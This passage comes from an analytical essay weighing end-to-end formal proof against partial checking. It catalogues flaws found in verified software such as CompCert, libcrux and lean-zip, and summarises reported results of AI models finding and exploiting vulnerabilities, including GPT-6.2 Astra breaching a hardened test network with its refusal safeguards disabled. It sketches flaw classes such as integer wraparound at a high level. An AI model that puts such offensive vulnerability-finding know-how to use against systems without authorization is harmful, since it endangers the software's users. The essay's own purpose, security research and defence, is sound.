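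Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that 12.7% of the flaws they studied, all reported to software makers, had more than one discoverer. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. An exploit seller named Brown told Motherboard that attacks last about one year on average, not seven. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that Ablon and Bogart's collection was small and perhaps unusual.

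The estimate of *N* also depends on how people search. If some flaws are much easier to find, attackers and defenders will both tend to find those, and the overlap will make the estimate too low. If the two groups search different parts of a program, the estimate will be too high. On a mailing list in 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in long experience, the bugs one person finds are strongly correlated with those others find. Rescorla (2004) agreed that independent rediscovery was an open question. In April 2026, Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* still listed the number of flaws among the unknowns.

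Even the higher figures favor the strict position over relying on finding and fixing flaws. If an attacker holds ten flaws and defenders independently have a 21.9% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find all ten is about one in four million. This result uses observed rates and supports Anderson's calculation. If flaws are sparse, a determined search might remove them all, but nobody would know whether any were left.

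Yet dense flaws don't justify proving everything, because they are most likely in large, fast-changing programs, which are also impractical to prove correct. Rescorla advised moving some effort from finding flaws to installing fixes faster and recovering from break-ins. The designers of the HACMS vehicles took a similar approach, expecting Linux to be full of flaws and building the vehicles to tolerate them.

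### The side effects of proof

Fisher and colleagues note that many verified systems also lack features, and that most run somewhat slower than their unverified rivals. The first rebuilt quadcopter could do only about 80% of the original's navigation between satellite waypoints when the red team received it. Ivory forbids programs to request memory as they run or to change the length of an array, which makes some ordinary programming awkward. Code from the verified compiler CompCert was 12% slower than code from GCC at a common optimisation setting, and a verified web browser, Quark, ran 24% slower than the software it was based on.

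Verified software is slower because each special route that programmers add to speed up a common case needs its own proof. Proof engineers therefore stop adding routes once the program is fast enough. A customer who needs the missing speed or feature may choose an unverified product and get no protection from the proof.

Supporters of proof reply that an unverified program might be "doing the wrong thing very quickly", as Fisher and colleagues put it. A proof can also show which checks a program can safely omit, as seL4's invariants do. RockSalt, a verified checker for untrusted browser code, ran faster than Google's own checker. The safety pilot of the Little Bird helicopter noticed no difference in handling. Supporters also point out that attackers cannot exploit the features a verified program leaves out.

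The objection that proof restricts how a system can be configured is harder to answer. The HACMS argument works for a fixed arrangement of components, and Klein and colleagues expect it to achieve less when the arrangement changes as the system runs, or when security depends on many large trusted components. A fixed arrangement is more practical for a helicopter than for a phone whose owner installs new applications every week. Supporters of proof can reply that security-critical devices should be built like the helicopter, but much of the market would then still have to rely on other methods.

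A proof applies to one version of the code, so even if the design stays the same, someone who must repair an urgent fault may have to choose between releasing an unproved change and leaving users exposed while specialists update the proof. Such specialists are scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide.

Supporters of end-to-end proof reply that the proof checker shows engineers exactly which steps no longer hold after a change, whereas a test suite may still pass after a harmful one. The work of repairing the proofs depends on the change. For seL4, it took less than a person-week when the group removed the two access violations, but years for the MCS features.

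## Where flaws in verified software have been found

Supporters and critics of end-to-end proof largely agree that most flaws in verified software will lie outside the verification boundary, so finding flaws there doesn't by itself favor either side. A flaw in the proved code itself would be strong evidence against the supporters. It also matters whether a more extensive proof would have caught the flaws outside the boundary.

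### Random tests of a verified compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared a checksum of the program's variables at the end of each run. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably at fault, so they did not need to know the right answer to any test.

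The comparison works only if the program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of behaviour that leave a program with no defined meaning, and 52 more on which compilers may choose freely. Csmith must avoid or neutralise all of them, and most of its complexity comes from doing so.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing.

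One of the eleven was CompCert, the compiler that comes with its own proof. Its first wrong answer was for the comparison

−1 ≤ (1 && *x*).

The comparison is true because its right-hand side is a logical "and", which can only be 0 or 1. CompCert's code for PowerPC processors evaluated it as false, apparently by treating −1 as an unsigned number, 4,294,967,295. This flaw and five like it were in the front end, which prepares the program for the proved part of the compiler. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of that code.

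Two more flaws came from the formal model of the PowerPC. A PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for an offset, enough for −32,768 to 32,767, but the model did not include this limit, and CompCert produced an offset of −44,432. The output was correct according to the model, but the assembler, which turns the compiler's output into numeric instructions, rejected it, so no faulty program resulted.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimising middle stages of every other compiler they tested. In CompCert, where those stages are proved correct, they found none in about six years of processor time. This is stronger evidence than a failed search usually provides, because the same search found bugs in ten unproved compilers. The HACMS helicopter tests had no such comparison. The result covers only the kinds of program Csmith could generate at the time, which excluded those using floating-point numbers,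 recursion or strings.

CompCert's proof also guarantees less than people may assume. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that the theorem applies only if the compiler succeeds. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. When the developers added 64-bit integers to CompCert, Csmith found several cases they had forgotten, according to a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. The compiler stopped with an internal error in those cases, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

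Monniaux and Boulmé also examine the tools used to prove CompCert correct. Coq, the proof assistant, has had about one critical bug a year, and some of these bugs let users prove false statements. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit such a bug without inspection or testing revealing the error. This argument assumes honest developers, so it does not apply to a proof supplied by an adversary.

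### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers, which have to agree even when messages go missing and machines crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, partly with a fuzzer that duplicated network messages and made disk operations fail.

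"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in the shim layer, the thin layer of unproved code through which the proved code uses the network and the disk.

Several of the shim flaws came from a false assumption about the network. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. If the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. In Verdi, the shim used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them inside a client's request, so an attacker could have inserted extra commands without knowing anything about the proof.

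One flaw is hard to assign to either the proved code or the rest of the system. Verdi's lead server crashed when another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. A function that came from proved code called itself once for each missing request until it ran out of stack memory. The proof did not account for the limit on stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues class the crash as a shim flaw because that limit belongs to the system that runs the code.

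IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once, although the server did so. To show the gap, Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include the requirement. The omission could still matter to a bank that relied on the proof to prevent double payments.

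The most alarming flaw was in IronFleet's build tool, which could pass any program as verified, even one containing a false assertion. The tool stopped reading the prover's output at a line giving the error count as zero, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. In the distributed version, the prover failed to start because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

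Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in the proved protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one of these in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems do far more and have far more users.

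They attribute the difference to redundancy. A proved component can violate its proved properties only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide it.

Most of the sixteen flaws support the case for extending the proof. An engineer who tried to prove Chapar's shim correct against a realistic model of UDP would have got stuck on the case where a message is repeated. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no shim flaws. But no extension of the proof would have revealed its missing requirement, because no later step depended on that requirement.

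### How HACL* and libcrux are proved and compiled

Cryptographic libraries offer a longer record of verified code in daily use. HACL* is a collection of encryption, signature and hashing routines that Firefox and Linux both use. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes how the team behind it works. Programmers write each routine in a restricted part of F*, a language for writing programs and proofs together. F* checks that the routine is memory-safe and computes what a short mathematical specification says. A tool called KaRaMeL then translates the routine into C, and an ordinary compiler turns the C into machine code:

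F* source (proved) → C → machine code.

Some routines are instead written in assembly language and have their own proofs. For the rest, KaRaMeL and the C compiler remain in the trusted base.

The 245,000 lines of verified F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of unproved C stubs, equal to about 1.3% of the generated code, handle differences between machines. In the code's nine years of use, Bhargavan and colleagues twice found an error in a specification and had to change both the code and the proof. More often, users found flaws in the stubs, such as in code that handles the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number. These flaws tended to appear on machines the project didn't test. Bhargavan doesn't give the total number of flaws, so their rate per line is unknown.

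Bhargavan is now at Cryspen, a company that develops a newer Rust library called libcrux. Part of libcrux is HACL* code converted to Rust, with unproved wrappers written by hand. For newer algorithms, programmers write the Rust first, and a tool called hax translates it into F* for proof. F* checks the source of HACL* directly but only a translation of this newer code, so an error in the translation could leave a valid proof about the wrong code.

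The newer algorithms include ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both designed to resist quantum computers. *Roughly one in twelve* lists the messaging app Signal and Microsoft's SymCrypt library among the users of libcrux's ML-KEM.

Bhargavan stresses that libcrux is a young library, that only some of its modules have proofs, and that the rest need careful testing. Two flaws had recently been found, one in a substitute for a processor instruction and one in a wrapper, but in February 2026 Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

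### Thirteen flaws and a dispute about the boundary

In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the security firm Symbolic Software, lists thirteen flaws in libcrux and its companion hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key. (The current version of the paper calls Cryspen "CE Labs".) Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi places the other four inside the verification boundary, in specifications and proofs.

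One of the nine resembles the two-byte variable in the heartbeat example. To encrypt a series of messages under one key, hpke-rs needs a different number, called a nonce, for each message, and it derives the nonces from a counter. The standard requires the program to stop before the counter passes 2⁹⁶ − 1. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains that hpke-rs checked for this limit but stored the counter in 32 bits, so the counter could never reach it. In released versions, the counter went back to zero after 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages, and the nonces began to repeat.

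With the same key and nonce, the cipher produces the same stream of bits *s* to hide two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂. An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted messages gets

(*m*₁ ⊕ *s*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *s*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit. The hidden stream cancels out, and anyone who can guess one message can read the other. At a thousand messages a second, the counter would take about fifty days to wrap around.

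A flaw in libcrux shows that a wrapper can fail even when the code inside it has been proved correct. The proved decryption routine correctly reports an error when someone has tampered with a message, but the wrapper responded by crashing the whole program, so a single bad message could shut it down. Code to handle the error properly already existed, but a programmer had disabled it.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* describes three of the four flaws that Kobeissi places inside the boundary. One is in the specification of ML-KEM, which shrinks numbers to *d* bits by rounding and later expands them again. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing. Expanding a number *x* divides by 2ᵈ, so the correct formula, rounding down at the end, is

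(3329*x* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) ÷ 2ᵈ.

When expanding a number, the specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Someone had evidently copied 1664 from the formula for shrinking, where it is correct because that formula divides by 3329. With *d* = 1, the specification expanded 0 to 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software states that the incorrect and correct expansion formulas disagree on every input. This is true for four of the five values of *d* it lists, but for *d* = 11 the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero.

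The Rust code used the correct formula and the specification did not, so nobody could have completed the proofs that the two matched. Symbolic Software argues that completing them would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition, but an engineer who tried would have got stuck and found the mistake. Trying would also have exposed another error in the specification, which left out a mathematical transform that the code applied. Fonseca and colleagues describe this kind of redundancy between code and specification. It failed here because nobody had checked the proof that connected the two. The module was on a list that the build accepted without checking, much like the gaps that the seL4 group marked with "sorry".

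The third flaw was a false lemma, which stated that a routine for reading 12-bit numbers returns only numbers that fit in one bit. F* would have rejected it, but the build skipped proof checks for slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned them on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the library must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips some proofs.

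The fourth flaw was in the model of a processor instruction. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports that a definition meant to multiply *x* by *y* multiplied *x* by itself. Cryspen's engineers had also listed facts about the operation, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero, and had F* accept them without proof. These facts contradict the definition, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. However, the engineers had hidden the definition from the automatic prover, which could use only the facts about ordinary multiplication. A proof that used only those facts would still be valid after someone corrected the definition, but a later proof might use both the facts and the faulty definition.

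None of these four flaws made the running program compute a wrong answer. They don't refute Bhargavan's statement that nobody had found a bug in verified code, if "verified code" means code whose proof a checker has accepted. But Kobeissi counts the specifications and proofs as part of what Cryspen sold as verified, and Bhargavan had counted two specification errors among HACL*'s bugs. A customer who read "verified" in Cryspen's documentation for code whose proof F* had skipped did not get the knowledge that Klein and colleagues saw as the benefit of proof.

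The two sides also dispute how each behaved. Symbolic Software (2026) says Cryspen rejected its four proposed fixes, accused it of irresponsible disclosure and blocked its account, then applied the same fixes without credit. Symbolic Software has since released a rival to hpke-rs, so neither side is neutral. But VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes*, an outside advisory, confirms the crash in the wrapper and a mistake in generating signature keys, and rates the flaws as a group high severity.

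Cryspen's position softened in March. It fixed two more flaws in its ML-DSA code on 4 March and credited the discoverer. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides firmly with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories". By 25 March, Cryspen had published its own advisories with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed.

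### How much of the deployed code has checked proofs

One of those ML-DSA flaws shows how a library can have many proved modules and still leave an important check unproved. An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, and a verifier must reject the signature if the size of any of them reaches a limit, which is 130,994 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. In libcrux, a programmer had doubled one term in the formula for this limit, raising it to 262,066. The signature format cannot hold a number larger than 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. A dishonest signer could have made signatures that libcrux accepted and other programs refused.

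F* checked 27 of the ML-DSA modules, which cover arithmetic and other low-level operations. The build accepted without proof the code that signs messages and checks signatures. An engineer who proved only the arithmetic would have had no reason to notice the wrong limit.

For ML-KEM, flyingpenguin reports that an average of 58.4% of deployed code had checked proofs. The version with special instructions for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones, had none.

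Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The two projects differed in how well their developers documented what they had proved and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

Even checked proofs depend on hax's translation of Rust into F*. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) constructed small programs whose translation omits or misrepresents something that matters for security, so F* can accept a program that is unsafe to run. Kobeissi wrote these examples to expose the weakness, and they are not flaws in libcrux. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* acknowledges that hax gives genuine assurance for simpler code, such as loops with a fixed number of steps. A proof that hax preserves the meaning of every program would answer the criticism, and the strict position already requires one.

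### Fuzzing a proved compression library

Lean is a proof assistant that is also a programming language. Between February and April 2026, Kim Morrison, one of Lean's main developers, used about 660 sessions of the AI coding agent Claude Code to build lean-zip, a library for compressing files, together with its proofs. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) gives its main theorem. If *C* compresses data and *D* decompresses it, then

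*D*(*C*(*x*)) = *x*

for every *x* smaller than the size limit of about one gigabyte.

This theorem guarantees that users get their files back. By itself, it gives little assurance against attackers, because it covers only what *D* does with the output of *C*, and an attacker can send *D* a file that no compressor produced.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in April of a program verified in Lean. A programmer asked an AI agent to find flaws in the code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the proofs would not lead the agent to give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, wrote 48 malicious files by hand, and executed the code more than 105 million times.

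The agent found two flaws. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which Morrison had not proved anything about. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and the program requested that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several billion gigabytes could crash the program.

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requested 24 + *n* bytes of memory, but it calculated the sum in 64 bits. For the largest possible *n*,

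24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps around to 23. The program then tried to read a practically unlimited amount of data into 23 bytes of memory. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4, and a malicious archive could trigger it through the same unproved reader. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), a new version on 14 April fixed it and made similar overflows stop the program safely.

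The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, in large part because ordinary Lean code cannot read past the end of an array, whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about that code. A memory-safe language gave the first HACMS quadcopter similar protection. A proof that covered the archive reader and the runtime would have exposed both flaws, but it would have had to include the C++ code that Lean users trust without proof.

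Lean's proof checker had a flaw as well. The release notes for Lean (2026) reported on 28 July that a malicious program could make the checker accept any statement as a theorem. A separate checker called nanoda did not share the flaw. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean flaw, showed that one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated flaw in nanoda, so running two checkers would not have been a complete defence.

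### The flaws by location

The table counts the flaws in these five cases. It leaves out CompCert's crashes, hardware leaks such as Spectre, and the flaw in Lean's checker, which nobody is known to have used against lean-zip. The false lemma in libcrux appears under "model or tool" because the build accepted it without checking it.

The zeros in the last column mean that nobody has reported a violation of a machine-checked property while the proof's assumptions held. For libcrux, the zero covers only the modules whose proofs F* actually checked. The columns also reflect where people searched. Csmith was used mainly to test the proved stages of compilers, while Kobeissi looked mainly for gaps between Cryspen's claims and its proofs.

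| Software | Specification | Model or tool | Unproved code at the boundary | Proved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2011) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 3 | 11, including the stack overflow | 0 |
| HACL* | 2 | None reported | Several, mostly in C stubs | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

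## Whether AI attackers find what partial checking leaves

The programmer who tested lean-zip had an AI agent search for flaws. Security teams and criminals now do the same, and their results are evidence about the strict position's fourth premise, that a capable attacker will find a remaining flaw before the defender removes it. Until this year, the evidence came mostly from calculations such as Anderson's and records of what human hackers had found.

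### Old flaws in heavily tested code

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in programs that fuzzers had been testing for years, using millions of hours of processor time. The model found the flaws by reading the code. For example, it looked for places where programmers had repeated a mistake they had already fixed elsewhere, or worked out which input a piece of logic could not handle. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster*, quotes the announcement and calls it amazing, but several readers disagreed. One complained that Anthropic had given details of only three flaws out of hundreds. Another thought that Ghostscript, one of the programs, was so old and untidy that any tool would find something in it.

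Two months later Anthropic published results for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, this time with figures for the effort required. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave each copy of the model a program, its source code and a request to find a vulnerability. They assigned different copies to different files, and the model could run the program to test its guesses.

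| Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a large fuzzing service | One run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points | 595 minor crashes, a handful of worse ones, and full control of ten programs |
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw that lets a stranger crash the machine, and several dozen other finds |
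| FFmpeg, which decodes video | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 | A 16-year-old flaw and several others |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | Several hours | A 17-year-old flaw that gives a stranger complete control of some servers |
| Linux kernel | Several thousand scans | No working attack from outside, but nearly a dozen ways for a local user to take full control |

On the OSS-Fuzz projects, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 minor crashes and never gained full control of a program. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten programs out of about a thousand, or 1%. So a single pass by a very capable attacker usually failed to take over a well-fuzzed program.

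The FFmpeg flaw closely resembles the two-byte variable in the heartbeat example. The decoder divides each video frame into numbered slices and records which slice each block of pixels belongs to in a table with 16-bit entries. The value 65,535 means "no slice", but nothing stops the slice counter from reaching it. Real frames have a handful of slices, and fuzzers never produced a frame with enough slices to expose the mistake. Someone reading the code can see the limit at once. An engineer trying to prove the decoder memory-safe would have had to show that no slice is numbered 65,535, and would have been unable to.

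In OpenBSD, one path through the network code looked unreachable because it required a number to be both below one value and above a larger one. But the code compared 32-bit numbers by subtracting them, which gives the right answer only when they are less than 2³¹ apart. Beyond that, the result wraps around, and a number can pass both tests. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the fair figure is the cost of the whole search.

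These results support the first premise of the strict argument, that partial checking leaves flaws, better than any earlier evidence did. They also weaken one excuse for tolerating rare flaws, that an attacker would have to guess what kind of mistake the programmer made. But the fourth premise was often false in the past. For example, the flaw in OpenBSD went unreported for 27 years, even though the system attracts careful scrutiny.

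### Flaws that never cause a crash

Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. They sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all were real. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. For example, a login routine that lets in a user without a password doesn't crash or read forbidden memory, and a fuzzer has no description of what the designers wanted the routine to do.

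Mythos Preview could often infer the intended behaviour from the code. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found several ways to become an administrator of a web application without logging in, and others to get past passwords and two-factor authentication. It also found mistakes in widely used cryptographic libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. Almost none of these had fixes in April, so the team withheld the details. The team had contractors review 198 of the model's reports of all kinds, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

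Logic flaws matter to the dispute because a memory-safe language, one of the best of the easier substitutes for proof, doesn't prevent them. A proof of functional correctness would catch them, provided the specification contains the rule that the code breaks. A proof engineer and a model looking for these flaws both need a statement of what the program ought to do, but the model can work from a rough guess.

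### Two flaws underneath PHP websites

In October 2026, researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. They had used AI models from OpenAI and Google in their audits, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026). OpenAI credits the security firm Calif with using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the flaws, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026).

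Both flaws were in PHP's runtime, the software that runs every PHP program. The Hacker News notes that a site was at risk even if its own code was secure, and that on some servers an attack would work before any of the site's code had run. Proving a PHP application correct would not have protected its owner. The flaw in Lean's runtime exposed lean-zip in the same way, though far fewer people depended on it. The PHP flaws are a good example of why the strict position requires a proof to extend below the source code.

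OpenAI says that AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did. But attackers were first to find a flaw in WordPress, which runs about a third of the web. The security firm Searchlight Cyber used an AI model to find a way to take over WordPress sites for about $25, then learned that attackers had been exploiting one of the flaws for two months.

### A hardened network with no planted flaw

Searches like these have no set standard of difficulty, and the people who run them choose what to publish. A fixed test avoids both problems. In April the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, used one such test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which it describes as small and weakly defended. Mythos Preview was the first model to break all the way through, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the institute.

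The institute then built harder networks. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. Its designers had analysed the likely threats and had the design reviewed, as the owner of a real network might. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth run stopped by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

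Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the success rate on this network is high. If the true rate were 78%, twelve straight successes would happen only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But all twelve attempts were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about how many other networks would fall.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that there was also no security team watching. Supporters of layered checking count such monitoring as one of the layers. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, long enough for a watchful team to notice an intruder and cut off access.

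The result doesn't fully support the case for end-to-end proof either. An attacker may use stolen passwords and careless permissions as well as software flaws to cross a network, and proving the software correct does nothing about the passwords or permissions. The test does show that a design review, a typical partial check, missed a route that a machine could find for less than $200. Under the attacker's condition from the case for layering, *pV* > *C*, when *C* is that low, few targets are too poor to be worth attacking.

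GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, but a few weeks earlier it had found a critical flaw in PHP with skilled people directing it. An attacker that can't finish a long operation alone may still find the one flaw it needs.

OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" level of cyber capability comes close to stating the fourth premise. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real systems without human help. The results for GPT-6 Astra fit "many" but not "all". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of challenges on real software and hardware in which the model has to find the flaws itself. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of those labelled elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14% to 17% of the challenges in each of the first three groups.

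### Barriers that held

The reports also describe attacks that Mythos Preview failed to build. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel that a stranger could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working attack, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. The model also found a memory error in a program, written in a memory-safe language, that hosts virtual machines. The error was in one of the few places where such a program has to handle raw memory, and the model could not build a working attack from it.

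Firefox is the clearest example. Researchers had several times escaped the sandbox, the confined process that handles web pages, by altering shared objects that the browser's privileged code relied on. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, made those objects unchangeable instead of fixing the cases one by one. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its logs later showed AI models repeatedly trying and failing to escape this way. Anderson had recommended changes of this kind, which remove many flaws at once and need no proof.

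Other layers of defence did worse. On Linux, Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to get a local user past all the defences, and experts said that some of its attacks would have taken them weeks to write. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which work by making an attack tedious may lose much of their value, while hard barriers keep theirs. But the line between the two is not sharp, since they count the random placement of the kernel in memory as a hard barrier, and the model got around it in at least one attack by using a second flaw to find the kernel's location.

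FreeBSD had a standard defence against the type of flaw the model found, but the version in use did not cover the affected routine because of how the programmer had declared one array. Someone listing FreeBSD's layers of defence would have counted this one, and only an attempted attack showed that it was missing from that routine.

### Defenders with the same tools

Anderson's equivalence result predicts that better tools won't change the balance between attackers and defenders if both have them, but one side may get them first. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, and Mozilla was among the early users.

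Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Of those 423, Mythos Preview found the 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla says the remaining 111 were split roughly equally among other bugs found by Mythos Preview, bugs found by other models, and bugs found by methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla therefore found about 345 of the 423 using AI models.

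Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. It did not check whether an attacker could exploit each one, and a single flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser. Several had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. One came from another 16-bit limit, which a web page could exceed with a table of more than 65,535 rows.

Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the flaws, though it was pleased with the trend. Tsai (2026), in *Hardening Firefox With Mythos*, quotes a more optimistic post by Mozilla's Bobby Holley: "Defenders finally have a chance to win". People were still finding flaws in other software by the autumn. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the Linux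 kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Rescorla's difficulty applies here too, because people were searching harder all the time, so the counts can't show whether flaws are sparse or dense. They do rule out the idea that years of fuzzing had left only a few.

A better question for the fourth premise is how many of the attacker's flaws the defender has also found. Let *q* be the chance that the defender has found any given flaw in the attacker's collection. If *q* is 21.9%, the figure Herr and colleagues measured for Android, a defender would almost never have found all ten flaws in a collection of ten. But two people who run the same model over the same files may well find mostly the same flaws. If *q* is 95%, the defender has a 60% chance of having found all ten, and if *q* is 99%, the chance is 90%.

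That helps only a defender whose model is at least as good as the attacker's. An earlier search of Firefox with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes, and Mythos Preview then found 271 more. If Mythos Preview would also have found the first 22, a defender with Opus 4.6 facing an attacker with Mythos Preview would have removed 22 of 293 flaws, a *q* of about 7.5%. The estimate is rough, since Mozilla also improved its methods between the two searches. Still, it suggests that the fourth premise now depends heavily on who has the newer model, and that a search finding nothing more protects much better against last year's attacker than against next year's.

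How long defenders will stay ahead is uncertain. Models that anyone can download trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, and its later tests found a smaller gap. The institute warns that the gap may not predict how soon downloadable models will match Mythos Preview. The NCSC reported in November that some criminals buy illegal access to models that can't be downloaded, rather than wait for ones that can.

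### Fixes that arrive late

A flaw remains useful to attackers until the people running the software install a fix, and finding the flaw is now the quickest step in that process. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, in part because people were checking the reports before sending them on. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and few projects can call on that many. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme with OpenAI that sends engineers to help. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and submitted 64 proposed changes. It also warns that the volunteers who maintain such projects now have to pick out the real flaws from many plausible but false reports.

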